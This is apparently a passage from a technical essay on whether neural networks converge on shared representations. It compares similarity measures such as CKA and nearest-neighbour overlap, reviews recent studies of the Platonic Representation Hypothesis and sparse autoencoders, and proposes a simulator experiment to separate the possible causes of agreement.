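These two literatures use the word "abstraction" differently. In Wentworth's sense, the temperature of a gas is an abstraction because it discards nearly everything about the molecules. A block in Li and colleagues' sense need not discard anything about its members, and the theorem leaves open only how a learner encodes them. Agreement on blocks is therefore no evidence that learners agree on what to ignore within them.

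Block identifiability supports part of the universality hypothesis. If two learners recover the same blocks, they draw on the same information, as the first subclaim requires. The blocks also form a definite list with no intermediate cases, which is a limited kind of discreteness. But each learner can mix the latents within a block in any invertible way, so the learners may share no individual concept.

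The concepts that matter for alignment may well lie inside the blocks. Chan, Lang and Jenner describe Wentworth's view that if advanced AI systems represent human values in a simple way, alignment mainly requires pointing a system at those values. A guarantee that the values are somewhere inside a large block, in an unknown and possibly very complicated form, would not be enough to point a system at them. Coarse agreement is enough when the task is only to separate the whole block from everything else, as when a classifier should respond to the object in a picture and ignore the lighting.

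### What each use of shared concepts requires

Translation between two learners requires the least agreement. If the translator has unlimited computing power and knows both models, any one-to-one relabelling is enough. In practice the translator also has to learn the conversion from examples, and the number needed depends on the equivalence. In the exact case, two inputs that both learners have represented are usually enough to work out a reordering and rescaling, because the ratio between a factor's two values is the same for both learners. An invertible linear map between embeddings of dimension M takes M inputs with linearly independent embeddings. For an arbitrary relabelling of infinitely many values, no finite number is enough, because the examples don't determine how to translate a new value.

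Linear probing requires an invertible linear map, or extended-linear equivalence if the concept lies in the part of the embedding that affects predictions. A separate invertible function of each factor is not enough. For example, if v is Gaussian, the best linear prediction of v from v³ explains only 60% of the variance in v, although a probe for whether the gear is faster than average still works perfectly. Nielsen and colleagues used mean canonical correlation. A perfect score on this measure means that linear probes transfer between two networks, but it does not show that their individual features match.

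Networks can be compared feature by feature only if their individual factors correspond. The weakest equivalence that guarantees this is a reordering combined with a separate invertible function of each factor. If these functions are continuous, each one always rises or always falls, so a researcher can match features by how they rank the inputs. Equivalence up to rotation is too weak. For example, if v and T are independent and have equal variance, a rotation can produce (v + T)/√2, which correlates at 0.71 with each of them and matches neither. The linear identifiability theorem for language models allows any invertible linear map, including rotations, so if the features of two language models do match one by one, something other than this theorem must explain it.

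## What measurements on trained networks show

If the linear identifiability theorem describes real networks, two networks with the same set of possible outputs and nearly the same predictions should have final embeddings that match after a linear map. The match should usually improve as their predictions get closer, although Nielsen and colleagues showed that it need not. The theorem does not cover networks with different data, different sets of outputs or another kind of readout, but the best-known measurements compare such networks, for example an image network and a language model.

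A theorem about recovering the latent factors behind data could cover pairs such as an image network and a text network. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in this form. In this version, one hidden space generates the data in every domain, through a different function for each domain, and training inverts that function up to some kind of transformation. The two networks would then agree because both recover the same latent factors. How closely they should agree depends on the transformation, so a test needs a similarity measure that ignores this transformation and little else.

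### What each similarity measure ignores

Researchers give two networks the same inputs, or matching ones such as a photograph and its caption, and compare the embeddings. Canonical correlation, which Nielsen and colleagues used, stays the same if either network's embeddings are transformed by an invertible linear map.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is stricter. Let X and Y be the two networks' embeddings, with one row per input and the mean of each column subtracted. In its linear form,

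CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA ignores rotations, reflections and a change of overall scale. It equals 1 only if the networks agree on all distances between inputs, apart from that scale, and the directions in which the embeddings vary most have the most influence on it.

Nearest-neighbour overlap is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours in one network that are also among its k nearest neighbours in the other, averaged over inputs. It does not measure how far away the neighbours are or how the more distant inputs are arranged.

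The plain and mixed gear networks from the last section show how much the choice matters. They embed a gear as (v, T) and (v + T, v + 2T) and always make the same predictions. If speed and temperature are independent and vary equally, the scores are:

| Measure | What it ignores | Score for the two gear networks |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation | Any invertible linear map | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection and overall scale | 0.72 |
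| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Everything except which inputs are closest | About 0.46 in a large sample |

A CKA of 0.72 is therefore compatible with perfect linear equivalence, and a CKA near 1 would show more agreement than the theorem guarantees. Canonical correlation matches the theorem best, but it needs many more inputs than dimensions. With 1,000 inputs and 4,000-dimensional embeddings, a linear map can usually fit even a random pairing of the inputs exactly.

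### Similarity that grows with ability

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) started the current debate with two comparisons, both based on nearest-neighbour overlap. One compared 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training data, grouped by how well they performed on a range of other visual tasks. Models in the more successful groups resembled one another more than models in the less successful groups did.

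"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares vision models with language models using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. It measures how often pictures that a vision model places close together have captions that a language model also places close together. This overlap increased roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text. CLIP models, which are trained on both images and text, overlapped with language models more than other vision models did, but the overlap shrank after further training on image classification.

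Huh and colleagues suggest that competent networks converge because each additional task rules out some representations, and because a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best one. They expect networks to converge to a representation of the joint distribution of events in the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that such a distribution is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. Knowledge of the distribution could be one, but their hypothesis does not specify the form of this knowledge. The version with a hidden generating space is more definite, but it assumes that this space exists and that training recovers it.

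Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that, under any version of the hypothesis, learners with different sensors may be unable to converge completely because they may have different information. For example, touch can reveal an object's shape but not its colour.

### Calibration against chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways in which larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more similar. One is that CKA rises with width. If two networks gave every input a vector of unrelated random numbers, their CKA on 1,024 inputs would be about 0.2 with 256 dimensions and about 0.8 with 4,096. Real embeddings vary mainly in fewer directions than they have dimensions, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. The chance level of nearest-neighbour overlap does not depend on width. It is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours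 among n inputs, or about 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

Network depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so their highest score is more likely to be high by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing of inputs many times, so that each picture gets another picture's caption, and repeat the calculation each time, including the search over layers. They set the new zero at the score that only 5% of shuffled pairings exceed and rescale so that a perfect score remains 1.

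Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned pictures. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that depends mainly on short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the networks matched in which inputs they placed close together but not in how close. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the original hypothesis, because networks that match on all distances also match on neighbours.

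Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that calibration can remove a real trend. The threshold for the highest score over layers depends on whichever layer has the highest chance level, and this need not be the layer where the networks agree. Suppose a small language model's best layer has a CKA of 0.40 with a vision model, and a large model's best layer has 0.50. Suppose also that another layer in each model has a high chance level, 0.20 in the small model and 0.40 in the large one. The calibrated scores are then

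(0.40 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.25 and (0.50 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.17

so the larger model appears less similar. If the chance levels of the best layers themselves are only 0.10 and 0.15, and the researcher chooses these layers in advance, the scores are 0.33 and 0.41, and the trend remains.

Shi and colleagues measured this in four families of language models. A trend of 1 means the score rises with every increase in model size, and −1 means it falls with each one.

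| Language models | CKA trend before calibration | CKA trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. The trend remained in the Pythia models, where the raw score grew faster. In comparisons of only middle layers or only last layers, calibration did not change the sign of the trend in any of the four families. The paper concludes that global convergence is an open question.

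Their results do not establish global convergence either. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA comparisons include only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Even a trend that remains after calibration can depend on how the embeddings are prepared, which has nothing to do with what the networks learned. In the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, the trends for CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap were 0.70 and 0.84 with the procedure of Huh and colleagues, but −1.00 and −0.92 when Shi and colleagues only scaled each embedding to length 1.

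Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, give another reason to doubt that chance explains the width effect. If each embedding is a sum of a few attribute directions, extra dimensions let these directions be closer to perpendicular, so unrelated attributes interfere less. Two wide networks may then agree more because both represent the attributes more cleanly. A test with random numbers cannot detect this, because random numbers have no attributes.

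### Agreement at coarse and fine scales

Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. Among 1,000 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may be just the other cars. Among a million pictures, there are thousands of cars, so which ones are nearest depends on finer details. Koepke and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the nearest neighbours in the vision model are cars in the same pose, while those in the language model are captions about the same model of car in any pose. They find that the overlap collapses in large datasets, and conclude that the networks share only coarse categories. They also report that newer language models do not continue the trend of increasing agreement with vision models.

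Shi and colleagues measured the same fall using 10 neighbours per picture. The median overlap between vision and language models was 9.1% among 256 pictures and 0.85% among 16,384. Chance would give 3.9% and 0.06%, so the overlap fell in absolute terms but went from about 2 times chance to about 14 times. The fine-grained agreement was clearly not accidental, but the models still disagreed about more than 99% of the closest neighbours in the larger set. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of pictures, the overlap stayed nearly stable, so part of the fall occurs because 10 neighbours are a smaller share of a larger dataset.

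The overlap fell fastest between vision and language models, fell more slowly between two vision models, and hardly changed between Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. The Pythia models share a model class, a dataset and an objective, whereas vision and language models differ in their inputs, outputs and objectives. This pattern fits identifiability theory but does not confirm it, since almost any account of representation would predict that more similar training gives more similar networks.

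Bangachev and colleagues tested the role of data more specifically. They compared language models with text embedding models, which turn a text into a vector for tasks such as search, on common English words. The models agreed more about frequent words, with disagreement falling roughly in proportion to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as ordinary sampling error would. We would expect this if the models differ mainly because they have not yet seen enough data. But rare words also differ in other ways. For example, language models more often split them into several tokens, and different models split them differently.

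### What untrained networks have in common

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.612 between pairs of trained models and 0.864 between models with the same architectures but random weights.

Width may contribute to the high score for untrained models, but it cannot fully explain it. The overlap of the five nearest neighbours was also higher without training (0.592 against 0.435), and the overlap expected by chance is only 0.006. A more likely reason is that random weights preserve much of the structure of the input. An untrained language model roughly mixes the random vectors for a text's tokens. Texts that share many words therefore get similar embeddings whatever the random vectors are, so two untrained models tend to place the same texts close together.

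A high raw score between two trained language models is therefore not evidence that training made them similar. Usama and Chang also conclude that training drives models apart from a shared starting point. This follows less directly, because the scores before and after training may measure agreement about different things. Two librarians who sort books by height will agree almost perfectly. If they later sort by subject, they will agree less often, but their agreement will show more about what they have learned. Testing models on texts that share a meaning but few words would help show whether training drives them apart or changes what they agree about, since untrained models should not place such texts close together.

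The comparison also depends on which layers it includes, and in Usama and Chang's results this choice changes the score more than training does. They report a CKA of 0.944 for the middle layers of trained models and 0.864 for untrained ones. The average CKA is 0.875 up to the first layer at which a linear probe can predict whether the model will answer correctly, and 0.274 after it.

The low figure for late layers does not contradict the linear identifiability theorem, which applies to the last layer. The models compared here come from different developers, split text differently and often give different answers, so they do not meet the theorem's conditions. Even if they did, their CKA could still be low, because CKA is not invariant to arbitrary linear maps. Roeder and colleagues found that the last layers of GPT-2 models were the most similar, but those models share a vocabulary and were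 trained in similar ways.

The similarity that untrained networks already show is probably a smaller problem for comparisons between vision and language. An untrained image network mostly reflects similarities between pixels and an untrained language model mostly reflects shared words, but two photographs with similar captions need not have similar pixels. Measuring the overlap between untrained networks on captioned pictures would show how much of the agreement between trained networks remains to be explained.

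### Shared information that models may not use

Usama and Chang tested whether models that share information also use it. They trained a linear probe to predict from one model's embedding whether that model would answer correctly, then applied the probe to another model. It was right 66% of the time, slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%). Removing the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers. The experiment shows that a shared, readable direction may have little effect on what a model does, but because the probe was weak, it does not show that models use none of the information they share.

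*The Concept of Representation in ML* gives a philosophical reason for such tests. An internal state that appears whenever a dog is in view may also appear for a certain pattern of light, or for a horse in fog. Determining which of these the state represents requires knowing what the rest of the system does with it, not just what it correlates with. Similarity scores compare correlations with inputs, so two networks could score highly without using the shared structure in the same way. This matters for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which claims that learners use the same concepts.

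### Individual features and sparse autoencoders

All the measures so far compare whole representations, while the hypothesis is about individual concepts. Some evidence at this level comes from work, cited by Huh and colleagues, that found "Rosetta neurons", single units that respond to the same visual patterns in a range of vision models. But most concepts in a network probably do not have their own neuron.

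Interpretability researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each embedding as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. They call these directions features and hope that each corresponds to a concept. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds learn different features, even from the same network and data.

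Because the network is the same in each run, the disagreement must come from the tool. To see how it can arise, suppose a network embeds "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" as four perpendicular directions of length 1, and a red circle as the sum of "red" and "circle". An autoencoder can learn four features and use up to two of them for each picture.

| | Separate features | Combined features |
|---|---|---|
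| Features | Red, blue, circle, square | Red circle, red square, blue circle, blue square |
| Features active for a red circle | Red, circle | Red circle |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the weights for a red circle | 2 | 1.41 |
| Largest cosine between two features | 0 | 0.5 |

Both solutions are perfect, but no feature in one matches a feature in the other. The closest pairs, such as "red" and "red circle", have a cosine similarity of only 0.71. A penalty on the sum of the weights would favour the combined features, while a preference for perpendicular features would favour the separate ones. The autoencoder is itself a latent variable model, and its latents are identifiable only if its assumptions exclude one of the solutions.

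So when autoencoders trained on two networks find different features, that is not evidence for or against the networks sharing concepts. One has to compare this mismatch with the mismatch between several autoencoders trained on a single network, because only the excess over that baseline could reflect a difference between the networks.

Bangachev and colleagues obtained more favourable results by comparing the whole pattern of active features rather than matching features one by one. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on a variety of models and found that the sparse patterns were often more similar across models, including across modalities, than the original embeddings were. They infer that the networks represent each object with the same few attributes but give those attributes different directions and weights.

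This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's result. In the example above, both autoencoders would give all red circles the same pattern, so the closest neighbours would be the same in both, although the autoencoders share no feature. Higher similarity between sparse patterns therefore does not show that the patterns encode the same attributes. It may also arise because the autoencoders discard small variations on which the networks differ. Bangachev and colleagues assume that feature directions are nearly perpendicular, which in the example would select the separate features. This does not settle whether real networks have a single set of features that fits the assumption.

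### Predicting the same world from different visual features

In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict what will happen next in a simulated environment. Each had a fixed vision network, which turned an image into features, and a predictor, which learned to forecast the next features from the past ones and an action. The predictors all had the same six-layer transformer design. The vision networks were four sizes of DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE, which are all transformers, and ResNet, a convolutional network.

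Each predictor's neighbourhoods were compared with those of a reference predictor based on the smallest DINOv2, in five environments including a maze and a rope task. Over ten rounds of training, the predictors with SigLIP and MAE features became more similar to the reference in most environments, while the one with ResNet features remained dissimilar.

The vision networks already resembled one another, so the predictors might have inherited the resemblance. To test this, Li and colleagues compared the similarity before and after the predictors. The similarity usually fell after the first round of training and then often rose again, while the predictors did not generally become more like their own vision networks. The later rise therefore seems to come from learning to predict, although it did not continue steadily in longer runs.

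They also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, with small trainable networks in between. With DINOv2 in front and SigLIP behind, the combination completed 90% of the tasks in a maze and 62% in a harder environment with a wall. With MAE in front, it completed 72% to 74% in the maze but at most 2% in the harder environment. The connecting networks were nonlinear, so even the successes do not show that the predictors differ only by a linear map.

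Li and colleagues attribute the gap between ResNet and the others to architecture. But ResNet also led to much worse planning (30% success in the environment with the wall, compared with 56% to 92% for the others), and its predictor had to forecast different features. The gap could therefore reflect ability or the learning target as well as architecture.

### Which explanations the evidence can rule out

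Trained networks may be similar for four main reasons: they learn from overlapping data, they have similar architectures, their training procedures favour the same solutions, or the structure of the world forces successful learners to adopt the same variables. Only the last gives a reason to expect very different minds to use the same variables. Each study design holds different factors constant, which limits what it can show.

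| Design | What the networks share | What the result counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision and language models on captioned pictures | The world, material that people selected, often a transformer architecture | Identical inputs or objectives as the only cause of agreement | Data, architecture, training and the world |
| Untrained language models | Transformer design and test texts | The claim that high similarity requires learning | Why trained models agree |
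| Pythia models with different seeds | Everything except the seed | Random starting points as a major source of fine-grained disagreement | All four explanations |
| Predictors with different vision networks | Environment, training data and predictor design | Inherited visual similarity as the only cause | Data, predictor architecture, training and the world |

Some experiments vary a single cause. Usama and Chang cite work by Zeyu Li, Emily Wenger and colleagues (2025) as evidence that overlap between datasets and between tasks causes similarity. Shi and colleagues varied the training of linear autoencoders, which use one matrix to compress their input and another to reconstruct it. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size agreed closely on distances, even though the data and architecture were identical. With weight decay, the runs agreed reliably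 from about 4,000 samples.

Weight decay broke alignment in the linear networks of Ziyin and Chuang, whereas it helped the autoencoders agree. The linear networks received differently transformed inputs, while the autoencoders drew theirs from the same distribution. A training choice can thus promote or prevent agreement depending on whether the learners receive the same inputs.

The training objective can also determine what kind of agreement is possible. Shi and colleagues used a small, exactly solvable model to compare two contrastive objectives, which teach a network to recognise inputs that belong together. With enough data, nearly all pairs of learners ranked the distances among eight inputs in the same order, but the distances themselves still differed. This would explain why neighbour overlap can be high when CKA is not. It does not seem to explain the disagreement among the pretrained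 vision and language models, because stretching or compressing one model's distances, beyond a simple linear adjustment, accounted for almost none of it.

The agreement between vision and language models is the best evidence that the world helps shape what models learn, because photographs and sentences are unlikely to be similar by accident. But people chose both the photographs and the captions, so the models may have picked up human categories rather than ones any learner would need.

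### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To separate the explanations, a researcher would have to change one cause at a time and compare only networks that predict equally well. A researcher could do this in a simulator. Suppose it shows red and blue balls and cubes on a table. In one world, red objects are heavy and blue ones are light. In the other, balls are heavy and cubes are light. Each combination of colour and shape is equally common in both worlds, so still pictures look the same, and only the motion after a push differs.

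The researcher trains networks to predict the effect of a push and then compares their embeddings of the same still pictures.

| What differs between the two networks | Explanation that predicts a large fall in similarity |
|---|---|
| Separate recordings of one world, with different cameras and a different mix of objects | Shared data |
| A transformer or a convolutional network | Shared architecture |
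| Optimiser, step size and weight decay | Training dynamics |
| Whether weight depends on colour or on shape | Structure of the world |

If the structure of the world matters most, networks from the first world should place a red ball near a red cube, and networks from the second should place it near a blue ball. This should hold across cameras, architectures and training procedures. Untrained networks of each kind would show how much similarity comes from the pictures alone. The researcher should choose the layers in advance, shuffle the pictures to find the chance level, and use several neighbourhood sizes. Fitting a linear map on some pictures and testing it on others would check the identifiability theorem's prediction. Training several sparse autoencoders on each network would give a baseline for comparing features.

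The effects of shared data and of the world's structure would still be hard to separate completely, because a network learns about the world only through data. But the design could show whether similarity persists after a large change in the data when the rule for weight stays the same. If similarity did persist, and changing the rule reduced it sharply, that would support the natural abstraction hypothesis better than any current measurement does. If changing the architecture reduced similarity just as much, agreement among today's transformers would be weak evidence about people or AI systems with other architectures.
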